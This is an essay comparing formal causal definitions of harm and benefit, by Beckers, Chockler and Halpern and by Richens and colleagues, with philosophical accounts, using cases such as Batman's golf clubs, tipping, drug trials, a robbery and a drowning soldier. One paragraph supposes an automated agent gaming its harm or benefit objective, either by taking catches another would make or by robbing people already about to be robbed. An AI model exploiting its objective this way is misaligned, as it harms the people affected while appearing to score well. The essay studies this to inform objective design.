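Batman's utility is 1 if he is alive and 0 if he is dead, and the default is that he is alive. H1 holds because his actual utility of 0 is below the default utility of 1. H2 holds because the heart attack is an actual cause of his being dead rather than alive. H3 holds because the cannonball would also have left him dead, and the condition allows ties. The heart attack therefore strictly harms him. By the same reasoning, Alice strictly harms Bob if his default is to keep his clubs.

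H3 excludes cases in which the alternative would actually have led to a worse outcome, such as an injury that prevents a more serious one. Harm and strict harm differ only in such cases, which require at least three possible outcomes.

The BCH definition can give strange results when two options are equally bad. Beckers and colleagues describe a person who has to choose which of two children lives. She most wants both to live, and has no preference between them. She chooses the first child. On the comparative account, the choice doesn't harm her, because choosing the second would have been just as bad. Under the BCH definition, we can hold fixed that the first child lives and change her choice to the second, so that both live. That outcome is better for her, so her choice strictly harms her, even though she couldn't have saved both.

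### Total harm and direct harm

Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by choosing which causal paths to count. Let g be the set of paths that count. The path-specific version of their definition is

h_g(a, y) = Σ P(y\* under ā in M_g, given a and y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

The only change from the earlier formula is the model M_g. In M_g, influences along paths in g take the values they would have had under the default action, and all other influences keep their actual values. If g contains every path, the result is total harm, as before. If g leaves out paths through some intermediate variable, such as another person's action, the result is direct harm.

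For the robbery, let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, E be 1 if Eve does, and B be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. Eve robs him only if Alice doesn't, and he keeps the clubs only if neither does:

E = 1 − A

B = (1 − A) × (1 − E)

Bob's utility is B, and the default action is that Alice leaves him alone.

| | Alice robs (A) | Eve robs (E) | Bob has clubs (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
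| Default action, all paths counted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Default action, path from Alice to Eve blocked | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total harm is 0 − 0 = 0, because Eve would have taken the clubs if Alice hadn't. If we block the path from A to E, Eve stays at home, as she actually did, so the direct harm is 1 − 0 = 1. Alice's claim to credit is weak, because the total benefit is 0. The benefit is also 0 if we count only the path through Eve and keep Alice's robbery as it was, because Eve can't take clubs that Alice already has.

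### Who chooses the paths?

Beckers and colleagues grant that this method gives the same results as theirs in the preemption cases if suitable paths are chosen. They object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths, which gives a modeller extra freedom to tailor the results. They want a more principled way to choose.

Treatment 2 from the previous section shows how much the choice can matter. It killed 200 of every 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would have died of the disease anyway. Suppose the model has separate variables for death from the drug and death from the disease, and that a patient killed by the drug can't also die of the disease. The definition then gives these figures for every 1,000 patients, compared with no treatment.

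| Paths | Harm | Benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All counted | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Blocked from death by the drug to death by the disease | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Also blocked from the treatment to death by the disease | 200 | 0 | −200 |

In the second row, all 200 deaths from the drug count as harm. In the third, the drug's cures also don't count as benefit, because the modeller has blocked the path through which the drug cures the disease. The trade-off theorem holds only in the first row, where benefit minus harm equals the 300 extra survivors.

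Richens and colleagues reply that analyses of harm and of treatment effects need the same inputs, namely a baseline treatment and, for path-specific effects, a choice of paths. In one example, patients in the control group of a badly designed trial receive extra care. A researcher would exclude the effect of that care to find out how good the drug itself is, but include it to find out how the patients in the trial fared. Richens and colleagues add that the BCH definition also needs an input, the default utility.

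They do offer a rule of thumb for judging how harmful an act is in itself, which is to leave out the paths that run through other agents' actions. This gives the right answer for Alice and Eve, but no other agent's action lies on the path from Batman's heart attack to the cannonball, so applying the rule would keep that path and give a result of no harm. The reply is also more useful to a statistician, who can report both effects, than to a court or someone writing a machine's objective, who must choose one.

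The BCH definition removes this choice from the modeller by considering every possible set of variables to hold fixed. A single set that yields a better outcome is enough. Richens and colleagues think this makes harm too easy to find, and give the example of a drowning soldier whose officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot if the officer tries, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

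The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't shoot, and the officer goes into the water, the second sharpshooter doesn't shoot either and the soldier lives. The officer's decision is therefore an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, since otherwise the sharpshooter who fired would have done no harm. The BCH definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The harm is strict because a rescue attempt would have ended equally badly.

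Total harm is 0 here because the second sharpshooter would still have fired. Direct harm is 0 for the same reason when both sharpshooters are held as they were. A modeller could get a harm of 1 by holding only the first sharpshooter fixed. Richens and colleagues say that nobody means to ask that question, which is reasonable but again relies on the modeller's judgment.

Searching every set also takes a lot of computation. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is intractable in general, but expect models of harm to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt this, and point out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

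### A theft that somebody makes good

Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $100. His colleague Eve sees this and gives him $100 out of pity, so he ends up with $1. Richens and colleagues use this example, without specifying the sum, to argue that one person's kindness shouldn't cancel the harm another person does.

The obvious default utility for Bob is $1, since that is what he had and what he could expect to have. His actual outcome is also $1, so H1 fails and Alice did him no harm under the BCH definition. To count the whole theft as harm, the default would have to be at least $101, but Bob seems to have no reason to expect that much. If Alice had stolen $500, the default would have to be $501, so it would depend on the size of the theft it is supposed to help measure.

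Total harm gives the same answer as the BCH definition with the obvious default. If Alice had stolen nothing, Eve would have given nothing, and Bob would have had $1. For direct harm, we block the path from Alice's theft to Eve's gift. Without the theft but with the gift, Bob would have had $101, so the direct harm is the full $100.

That comparison is with a situation that would never have arisen, since Eve gave the money because of the theft. But it makes the harms and benefits add up to Bob's actual change in wealth. Eve's gift benefited Bob by $100, because without it he would have been $99 in debt. If Alice harmed him by $100, the two cancel, which fits the fact that he has the same $1 as before. If her harm is 0, the total is a $100 benefit, even though he has no more money than he started with.

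For cases of preemption, Beckers and colleagues mention variables that record the state of affairs at a particular time, which may avoid the problem. If the outcome is Bob's balance just after the theft, he is $99 in debt, which is below the default of $1, so Alice harmed him. Feinberg gave a similar answer about the taxi passenger, and Perry's question about why the comparison should stop at that moment applies to both.

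### A catch that made no difference

Preemption has a counterpart in rescues that would have happened anyway. In 1995 the philosopher Michael McDermott described a fielder who catches a cricket ball on its way towards a window, with a solid brick wall between the fielder and the window. People tend to say that the catch didn't prevent the ball from breaking the window. If the wall is replaced by a second fielder who would certainly have caught the ball, people are more inclined to say that it did, even though the window was equally safe in both cases. In 2000 John Collins suggested that people judge the cases differently because it is more far-fetched to imagine the wall failing to stop the ball than the second fielder missing the catch.

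This becomes a question of benefit if Bob replaces the window, Alice the first fielder and Carol the second. Carol catches the ball only if Alice doesn't, and Bob is unhurt if either catches it. The equations are the same as in the robbery, except that the outcome is good instead of bad.

On the comparative account, Alice's catch doesn't benefit Bob, because Carol would have caught the ball otherwise. Total benefit is 0 for the same reason, but direct benefit, which holds Carol's actual behavior fixed, is 1. Replacing Carol with the wall leaves the equations unchanged, so the formulas give the same results. The rule of thumb about other agents gives Alice credit when the backup is Carol but not when it is the wall, because it blocks only paths that go through another agent's action. This matches the common intuition about the catch, even though the rule fails for Batman.

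Alice's catch is an actual cause of Bob's being unhurt, since he would have been hit if she had missed and Carol had still done nothing. In the wall case, whether the catch is a cause depends on whether the model includes a variable for the ball hitting the wall. If the model says only that Bob is safe behind a wall, the catch isn't a cause. Causing a good outcome isn't enough for a benefit, and Beckers and colleagues doubt that benefit is always the reverse of harm. If we reverse their definition of harm anyway, a benefit requires an outcome better than the default. If the default is being unhurt, Alice doesn't benefit Bob even when nobody is behind her.

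Whether an agent's objective counts direct or total harm and benefit affects how the agent behaves. An agent rewarded for direct benefit would gain by pushing in front of Carol to make catches that she was about to make. An agent penalized only for total harm could rob anyone who was about to be robbed anyway, without penalty. A designer could avoid both problems by penalizing direct harm and rewarding only total benefit. Alice the robber would then score −1 and Alice the catcher 0. But the trade-off theorem would no longer hold, because the agent would be penalized for robbing Bob even though the robbery left him exactly as well off as he would have been under the default.

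## Golf clubs, tips and the untreated patient

Bradley's other main objection to the counterfactual comparative account is that it counts some failures to benefit as harms. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, and Hanna quotes his reason: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person."

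Philosophers call this the omission problem, or the failure-to-benefit problem. Beckers and colleagues report that Bradley thought this problem and preemption were both very serious, and the two help explain why he wanted to replace the notion of harm. Most people also think that harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit him. If a definition counts both as harm, a rule against harming people seems to forbid Batman from keeping his own golf clubs.

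### Did Batman harm Robin?

Hanna first replies that the comparative account is about events, and an omission may not be an event. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might have stayed undecided, or never had the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. So the account doesn't clearly imply that the decision harmed Robin. The golf clubs are different because Batman intended to give them to Robin and then changed his mind. Hanna assumes that Batman would otherwise have handed them over, and accepts that the change of mind harmed Robin.

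He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, and did so only by changing Batman's mind. If Batman's change of mind didn't harm Robin, neither did the Joker. Preventing a benefit can be a harm, as when a thief steals medicine on its way to someone who will die without it.

One reply to the argument is that the Joker was active and Batman merely passive. Klocksiem defended this reply in 2012 with the case of Archie, who buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Archie's intention to give the hat away was shaky, he would probably have kept it even without that particular decision, so the decision left Jughead no worse off. Hanna agrees if Archie was being selfish. But suppose a fashion critic mocks the hat, and Archie keeps it because he worries that Jughead won't like it. Archie's intention was then firm enough that he might well have given Jughead the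 hat if he had ignored the critic, so Klocksiem's account implies that Archie's change of mind harmed Jughead.

The other way to resist is to deny that the Joker harmed Robin, because golf clubs are too trivial. Hanna thinks the harm was real but small, and says anyone who disagrees can add a minimum size for harms to the account. A minimum doesn't help if Batman was going to give Robin a large sum of money instead. Hanna grants that the harm would then be large, but he denies that Batman would have had a strong reason not to change his mind. In his view, the account identifies harms, and other parts of moral theory determine how much they matter.

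The philosopher Duncan Purves gives a version without the Joker. Before packing the clubs, Batman takes a few swings to check for defects, finds that they feel much better than his own, and keeps them. Swinging a golf club is clearly an event, so if Batman would otherwise have given Robin the clubs, the comparative account implies that the swings harmed Robin. Purves concludes that anyone who wants harming to be morally worse than failing to benefit needs a distinction between making something happen and allowing it, which the comparative account lacks.

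Feit agrees with Hanna that cases like this involve harming, and in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) he classifies them as preventive harm. This view is easier to accept if a harm can be morally minor, and some defenders of the account suggest that moral theory should give harm a smaller role than philosophers usually assume. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that Feit's defence of this kind fails.

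Klocksiem's later proposal, in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, separates principles about whether a harm exists from principles about who is responsible for it. He can then keep comparing how Robin fares with how Robin would have fared, and use other principles to decide whether to hold Batman responsible. *Doing Harm*, a reply in the same journal, raises three sets of problems for his approach.

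De Villiers-Botha (2018), in an article also called *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that the omission and preemption problems have the same source. The comparative account is supposed to be neutral between theories of well-being, but people's judgments of harm depend on their implicit views about well-being, which the account cannot accommodate. This might explain why withholding golf clubs seems different from withholding medicine, even if both leave a person worse off than he would otherwise have been.

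### The same equation with different defaults

The formal definitions avoid the omission problem by choosing a default action. In Richens and colleagues' version, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Let A be 1 if she gives him the clubs and Y be 1 if he has them, so that Y = A. Richens and colleagues judge that Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob anything, so the default action is A = 0. Alice's actual action is the same as the default, so Bob's outcome is also the same and the harm is 0, regardless of how much he values the clubs.

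Beckers and colleagues use the same equation for Batman and Robin. Batman's decision is a but-for cause of Robin having no clubs, which is the worse outcome for Robin. But nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect clubs, so they set the default utility to that of having none. Robin's outcome is then no worse than the default, so the first condition of their definition fails.

Changing the background can reverse the judgment of whether an act is harmful. Richens and colleagues change their example so that Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has paid for his clubs in advance. Beckers and colleagues make Batman a professional golfer and Robin his caddy, who has received a new set of clubs at the start of every season. In another of their examples, Batman does not tip a waiter. This seems harmful in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in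 European countries where nobody expects one. With a utility of 1 for receiving the clubs or the tip and 0 for not receiving them, the results are as follows.

| Background | Default | Harm of not giving |
|---|---|---|
| Alice owes Bob nothing | No clubs | 0 |
| Bob has paid the clerk in advance | Clubs | 1 |
| The caddy gets clubs every season | Clubs | 1 |
| Waiter where nobody expects a tip | No tip | 0 |
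| Waiter in the United States | Tip | 1 |

Every row of the table has the same equation, action, outcome and utilities, so the verdicts differ only because the defaults differ. Both definitions give these verdicts, because with two options it makes no difference whether the default is an action or the utility that results from it.

Both groups see the freedom to choose the default as an advantage, but it can make the reasoning circular. Richens and colleagues choose the default in the golf-clubs case by first judging that Alice has no obligation to Bob. Nobody can then argue that Alice had no obligation because she did Bob no harm, since the measurement of harm already assumes that she had none. The comparative account avoids this circularity, but it has to count Batman's keeping the clubs as a harm.

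### How large is the harm?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the BCH definition to measure the size of a harm. Let o be the person's actual outcome, u her utility and d the default utility. Take any alternative action x′ and outcome o′ such that the agent's action, rather than x′, is an actual cause of o rather than o′. The harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

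For each such alternative, the shortfall is how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. The harm that the action caused is the largest shortfall, or 0 if there are no such alternatives.

Their example also involves a tip. Alice's bill comes to $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The customary tip is 20%, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash, and the restaurant takes only cash tips. If she leaves all $5, she does the waiter no harm, because she couldn't have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she instead has $30 and leaves $12, the harm is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, because it is measured from the customary tip even though she could have left more than that.

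The result is less straightforward with a default action. If the default is to leave 20%, a tip of $5 falls short by 0.15, even if Alice has nothing more to give. A modeller who uses the Richens definition would have to notice this and choose a different default.

Beckers and colleagues also use the formula to show how a patient's habits can affect a medical decision. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable without curing him, which has a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures him completely, for a utility of 1, but carries a 10% risk of death.

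If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1. Medication leaves him 0.5 worse off in the 90% of cases in which surgery would have cured him, so its expected harm is 0.45. In the other 10%, surgery leaves him 0.5 worse off than medication would have, so its expected harm is 0.05. Beckers and colleagues leave out the limit set by the alternative outcome, so their figures are somewhat larger, amounting to 0.5 and 0.1, but surgery still does less harm.

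If the patient has taken the medication for years and got used to it, the default is 0.5. Medication then does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05, so an agent that minimises expected harm will choose medication. Beckers and colleagues think this captures the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But the agent would make the same choice even if surgery killed only one patient in a million, because missing out on a complete cure no longer counts as a harm.

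The cure could still count as a benefit. Beckers and colleagues suggest replacing the single default with a range, so that outcomes below it are harms, those above it are benefits, and those within it are neither. If guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper present harms the child and a more expensive one benefits her.

### Duty, expectation and usual practice

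The philosopher Joseph Raz measured harm against what people owe each other. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes him as writing, "One harms another by failing in one's duty to him". In his view, harming someone can mean leaving him worse off than he ought to be, as well as worse off than he was before. Raz used this argument to reconcile Mill's harm principle with a government that actively provides people with worthwhile options. He thought the government has a duty to provide these options, so it harms people if it doesn't.

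Duty explains why the clerk harms Bob but Alice the acquaintance doesn't. It also explains why breaking a promise to water a neighbour's plants can be a harm, another case Beckers and colleagues mention. But if harm depends on duty, the same circularity returns, because harm can't then explain why people have the duties they do.

A person can reasonably expect a benefit that no one has a duty to provide. Batman may never have promised his caddy, Robin, anything, but after enough seasons Robin will reasonably count on new clubs. If the baseline is what Robin expects, Batman harms him by stopping, while a golfer who has never given his caddy anything does no harm by continuing to give nothing. It is strange that Batman's past generosity makes him the one who does harm, although Robin may have planned his season around the clubs.

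Usual practice is easier to observe than duty or expectation, and clinical guidelines describe it. But usual practice may be bad. If every doctor in a region neglected a treatable disease, the neglect would not count as harm when compared with usual practice. It would count as harm when compared with a duty to treat, or with the expectations of patients who had read about the treatment elsewhere.

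Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind about a system that examines brain scans for tumours. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. Both sides agree that the patient would probably have survived if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the patient's outcome should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. The family compares it with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default utility, which a court would still have to settle.

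### Four baselines for an untreated patient

The model with two treatments and three hidden traits can also measure the harm of doing nothing. Suppose that nobody treats a patient.

- Measured against no treatment, the harm is 0, because the action and the default are the same.
- Measured against treatment 1, the harm is the probability that she is neither robust nor resistant to it, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
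- Measured against treatment 2, the harm is the probability that she is neither robust nor allergic to it, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
- Measured against the best option for each patient, the harm is the probability that she is not robust and at least one of the drugs would have saved her, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.46.

Leaving patients untreated does more harm relative to treatment 2 than relative to treatment 1, even though both treatments have the same survival rate. Of 1,000 untreated patients, 400 die whom treatment 2 would have saved, and 100 survive whom it would have killed. Under the Richens definition, those 100 count as a benefit and aren't subtracted from the harm.

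Richens and colleagues use the first two baselines to distinguish between people who fail to treat a patient. If the guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor neglects to give it, the natural comparison is with treatment 1. A patient who then dies can't have been robust, so there was a 60% chance that treatment 1 would have saved her, and the harm is 0.6. If a bystander with no duty of care doesn't treat her, the natural default is not treating, so the harm is 0 and he only failed to benefit her.

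The BCH definition has more trouble separating the doctor from the bystander if both are with the same patient and either could have given her the drug. A default utility describes how the patient ought to fare, whoever is there. Suppose she dies and the drug would have saved her. If the default is that she survives, both of them harm her. If the default is that the disease takes its course, neither does. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context, but the doctor and the bystander are in the same context, so a modeller would need two default utilities for one patient at one moment to reach different verdicts about them.

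### Comparing with the best option

Some philosophers measure harm against the best available option. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, discusses Melinda Roberts's version, which he calls the Maximizing Account. On this view, an action harms a person if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have left that person better off.

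Carlson's darts example shows the appeal of this view. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting a thin ring around it, which you can't do at will, wins $1,200. Hitting board 2 wins $100. Suppose you hit board 1 and would otherwise have hit the ring. The comparative account implies that hitting the board harmed you. Suppose instead you hit board 2 and would otherwise have missed everything. The account then implies that hitting board 2 benefited you. But you have no reason to choose a benefit of $100 over a harm that leaves you with $1,000. The Maximizing Account ranks the boards correctly because it compares each throw with the best available one. Carlson adds that this only helps with actions, and that the same problem recurs with events nobody chooses, such as the results of a coin toss.

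The Maximizing Account, however, makes the omission problem worse in the Batman and Robin case. It implies that Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs, whatever he intended, and also by keeping the Batmobile. If Batman gives Robin the clubs but could have added a bag, he still harms him by leaving it out.

Under the best-option baseline, the two drugs also become equally harmful. A patient dies after treatment 1 if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.2. Treatment 2 would have saved her with a probability of 0.8, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A patient dies after treatment 2 if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. She would have had a 0.8 probability of surviving with treatment 1, so the harm is also 0.16. The same method gives the harm of every option against every baseline.

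| Option chosen | Against no treatment | Against treatment 1 | Against treatment 2 | Against the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Richens and colleagues object to the last column because treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, yet it comes out as harmful. Doctors usually describe the harms of a medicine by comparing patients who take it with patients who take a placebo. If another drug would have helped some patients more, doctors call the first drug less effective for them, and call it harmful only if those patients would have done better untreated. Richens and colleagues accept that the best option may be the right comparison for a doctor who can see which patients are resistant or allergic. Such a doctor could save 960 patients in every 1,000,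 while one who can't see these traits can save 800 at most, and under this baseline the difference still counts as harm she caused.

The BCH definition gives different figures, a harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured, because such effective treatments exist, and they consider every alternative. The difference between the treatments comes from 40 patients in every 1,000 who are allergic, resistant and not robust, so they would die whatever the doctor did. If they take treatment 2, the drug kills them before the disease can, so the drug is an actual cause of their deaths. If they take treatment 1, it does nothing and the disease kills them. The definition therefore ranks treatment 1 ahead of treatment 2, as Richens and colleagues say doctors do, but only because of these 40 patients.

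Beckers and colleagues in turn object to using no treatment as the default. With that default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing seems preferable to treatment 2. This is true for an agent that only minimises harm, but the harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues also counts benefits, so it withholds treatment 2 only if its harm aversion is high, as they recommend for medicine. If the default is treatment 1 instead, treatment 2 has a higher survival rate and a lower expected harm than no treatment, so a harm-averse agent will prefer it whatever its harm aversion.

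The default can also reverse the choice between the two drugs. If the guidelines prescribe treatment 2 and the agent measures harm against them, treatment 2 has a harm of 0 and treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an agent with any harm aversion chooses treatment 2. That is the opposite of the preference that Richens and colleagues set out to explain. A harm-averse agent will tend to favour its default, because switching to an equally good drug harms some patients while benefiting others just as much.

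### A doctor who follows the guideline

Beckers and colleagues object that, under the Richens definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes a medication, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is much worse than her original condition. They say that the doctor clearly harmed her, even though prescribing the medication was the right decision. But the most obvious default is to follow the clinical guideline, as the doctor did, so the definition gives a harm of 0.

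Suppose the patient's utility was 0.7 with her original condition and is 0.1 after the reaction, and the default utility is 1, for good health. If the only alternative was not to prescribe, the BCH formula gives min(1, 0.7) − 0.1 = 0.6. The Richens definition also gives 0.6 if the default action is no treatment, but 0 if the default action is following the guideline.

Richens and colleagues reply that they claimed only that an action does no harm compared with itself, not that a default action is harmless. Their claim is trivially true, just as a drug has no effect compared with itself. They also deny that their definition counts every morally preferable action as harmless. If treatment 1 is unavailable, giving treatment 2 may be right, but it still has an expected harm of 0.10 compared with no treatment.

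They discuss a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2 to a patient who dies of an allergic reaction. Whether the treatment harmed the patient depends on what the drug did, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do, so the default should be no treatment, and the harm is 0.5, as before. Someone investigating the doctor for negligence would ask whether the patient would have done better under the guidelines, and the answer is no.

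This is a good answer for people who can ask both questions after the event, but it is less helpful to someone designing an automated agent, who has to choose a default in advance. If the default is to follow the guideline, the agent receives no penalty for a reaction to a recommended drug, however severe. If the default is no treatment, the agent is penalised for the reaction but not for leaving a patient to die of a curable disease. A designer could penalise the agent for both by measuring each patient's harm against each default and using the larger figure. But this is a step towards the best-option measure, which Richens and colleagues reject for these drugs.

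## The bystander and the robber

When a patient dies of an untreated disease, the only conduct to judge is that of the people who could have treated her. In a robbery, we can also judge the robber's conduct, and most people judge the robber very differently from a bystander who could have stopped the robbery.

Richens and colleagues use such a case against the BCH definition. Alice could give Bob her golf clubs, but she has no obligation to and keeps them. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Eve robs him. Richens and colleagues say that Alice merely failed to benefit Bob.

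Let A be 1 if Alice hands over a club and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if Eve robs Bob and 0 otherwise. Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice does not hand over a club, so E = 1 − A. Bob's utility depends on whether he keeps his money and whether he has a club. The utility values are only illustrative.

| | Bob has no club | Bob has a club |
|---|---|---|
| Eve robs him | 0 | 0.2 |
| He keeps his money | 0.8 | 1 |

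### One default for two people

Under the BCH definition, Eve harmed Bob only if his actual utility of 0 is below the default (condition H1), so the default must be above 0. But H1 compares Bob's outcome with his default regardless of whose conduct is being judged, so Alice meets it too. She meets H2 because Bob's utility would have been 1 if she had given him a club, and H3 because that alternative is better than what happened. With this default, Alice therefore strictly harmed Bob as well.

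In the case where Batman keeps his golf clubs, Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by setting the default at having no clubs. Here, the corresponding default is Bob having neither a club nor his money, which has a utility of 0. With this default, Alice did no harm, but Eve did none either.

The size of the harm doesn't help either, because no default makes Eve's harm larger than Alice's. Bob can expect to keep his money but not to receive a club, so the obvious default is 0.8, and each woman then harmed him by 0.8. If the default is 1, Eve's harm is still 0.8 but Alice's is 1, because Bob also missed out on the club. If a hundred golfers had walked past, each of them would have strictly harmed Bob, since a club from any one of them would have stopped Eve.

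Under the Richens definition, a modeller can set a separate default action for each woman. If Eve's default is to leave Bob alone and Alice's is to keep her clubs, Eve does a harm of 0.8 and Alice does none. A default utility can't separate the two cases in this way because it is set for the victim, and Bob has only one. The result still depends on first judging that Alice owes Bob nothing. Philosophers who agree with Feit that failing to benefit someone can harm him may accept that Alice harmed Bob, but they would presumably still want Eve's harm to be greater.

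### Letting the default vary with the question

Beckers and colleagues let the default utility vary with the context, but Alice and Eve share a context, just as the doctor and the bystander did. The default would have to depend on whose act is being judged for the verdicts to differ.

In the current version of *Quantifying Harm*, revised after Halpern's death in February 2026, Beckers and colleagues remark that, in a fixed context, one could take the default utility to be the utility of a default action. If we do this separately for each woman, Alice's default is to keep her clubs, which leaves Bob at 0, so she doesn't harm him. Eve's default is to leave him alone, which puts him at 0.8, so she harms him. This works, but only by replacing Bob's default with a separate one for each agent, as Richens and colleagues recommend. Beckers and colleagues make the remark while comparing the two approaches,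 and their main text doesn't discuss the robber.

They could also separate harm from blame. The current version ends by calling for a theory of moral responsibility that covers both, and Alice seems blameless because she knew nothing about Eve. But her ignorance can't be the main factor, because Richens and colleagues would still measure no harm if she had known. It would also be odd to say that Alice harmed Bob blamelessly while Batman didn't harm Robin at all, when both merely kept their own golf clubs.

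Some researchers define responsibility without any default. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if she had an action that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did. Eve had such an action, but Alice didn't, provided that Eve was free to rob a man with a golf club, however unlikely that was. Alice would also be responsible if she could have locked a door that Eve couldn't open.

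*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes another notion, under which an agent sees to a harm if her action removes the last possibility of a harmless outcome. At most one agent can do this in any sequence of decisions. After Alice keeps her clubs, Eve can still walk away, so only Eve sees to the harm. This is the intuitive answer, but it follows because Eve acts last. If Eve instead pushes a cart towards Bob and Alice then stands by with a wedge in her hand, Alice removes the last possibility of a harmless outcome, so she sees to the harm and Eve does not.

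### The officer and the drowning soldier

Alice could have prevented the robbery, but the officer on the riverbank couldn't have prevented the drowning soldier's death. If he had swum out, the first sharpshooter would have fired instead of the second. Unlike Alice, the officer has a responsibility to help if he can, so the natural default action is to swim out. The harm he causes is still 0 under the Richens definition.

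The BCH definition counts the officer's decision as a strict harm. H3 depends on what would really have followed from a rescue attempt, but it doesn't rule out this verdict because it allows ties and the soldier dies either way.

Richens and colleagues remark that H3 implies H2 and doesn't involve holding other facts fixed. They conclude that strict harm is essentially their own measure, taken over every possible default action and cut off at the default utility. If so, the officer did no strict harm. But H3 would imply H2 only if it required the alternative to be better, and it also holds for events that made no difference. If a private on the bank sneezed while the soldier was drowning, H3 holds for the sneeze because the soldier would have died even without it, but H2 doesn't because the sneeze caused nothing.

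Beckers and colleagues intend ties to count. They discuss ties in an appendix as the cases where strict harm departs from the comparative account. Their verdict that the heart attack strictly harms Batman depends on a tie, since the cannonball would have killed him anyway. If H3 required a better alternative, the officer would no longer strictly harm the soldier, but the heart attack would no longer strictly harm Batman either. The officer would still have caused harm in the weaker sense, which doesn't involve H3. The quantitative formula in the current version leaves H3 out, so if the default is that the soldier lives, the officer's harm is 1, the largest possible.

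Richens and colleagues don't mention another odd result of their equations for this story. In the equations, the soldier survives only if the officer rescues him and neither sharpshooter fires. If the second sharpshooter had held his fire, the soldier would have drowned, and holding other facts at their actual values doesn't change that. So the shot isn't an actual cause of the death. Under the BCH definition, the officer harmed the soldier but the man who shot him didn't, whatever the default utility. A modeller can correct this by adding separate variables for drowning and for death by gunshot, as Beckers and colleagues did with Batman's two threats. The shot then counts as a cause, but so does the officer's decision.

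The officer's decision determines who kills the soldier but not whether he dies, like the lever that sends a cart down one of two tracks that both lead to Bob. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account would work equally well with other definitions of actual causation. A definition that didn't count such switches as causes would solve the problem in the officer's case but not in Alice's, because her decision was a but-for cause of Bob's loss.

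### Handing over the club

If Alice gives Bob a club, Eve stays away and Bob has both the club and his money. How much Alice has benefited him depends on her default action. If her default is to keep the clubs, she has benefited Bob by 1, with 0.8 for the money and 0.2 for the club. If her default is to hand one over, perhaps because she is his bodyguard, she has benefited him by 0 because she only took the default action.

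Beckers and colleagues also define a measure of benefit that is symmetric to BCH harm. It is the amount by which the actual outcome exceeds the default or the alternative, whichever is higher. The table compares the story in which Alice keeps her clubs and Eve robs Bob with the one in which Alice hands over a club.

| Definition and default | Eve's harm if she robs Bob | Alice's harm if she keeps the clubs | Alice's benefit if she hands one over |
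|---|---|---|---|
| Richens, Alice keeps her clubs | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Richens, Alice hands one over | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| BCH, default utility 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BCH, default utility 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| BCH, default utility 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Only the top row gives the verdicts that most people would expect when Alice owes Bob nothing. Replacing the single default utility with a range, as Beckers and colleagues suggest, can't reproduce these verdicts. Eve's harm is at most the bottom of the range and Alice's benefit is at most 1 minus the top, so the two can't add up to more than 1, but in the top row they add up to 1.8. With a default utility, attributing more harm to Eve for the robbery limits how much benefit we can attribute to Alice for preventing it.

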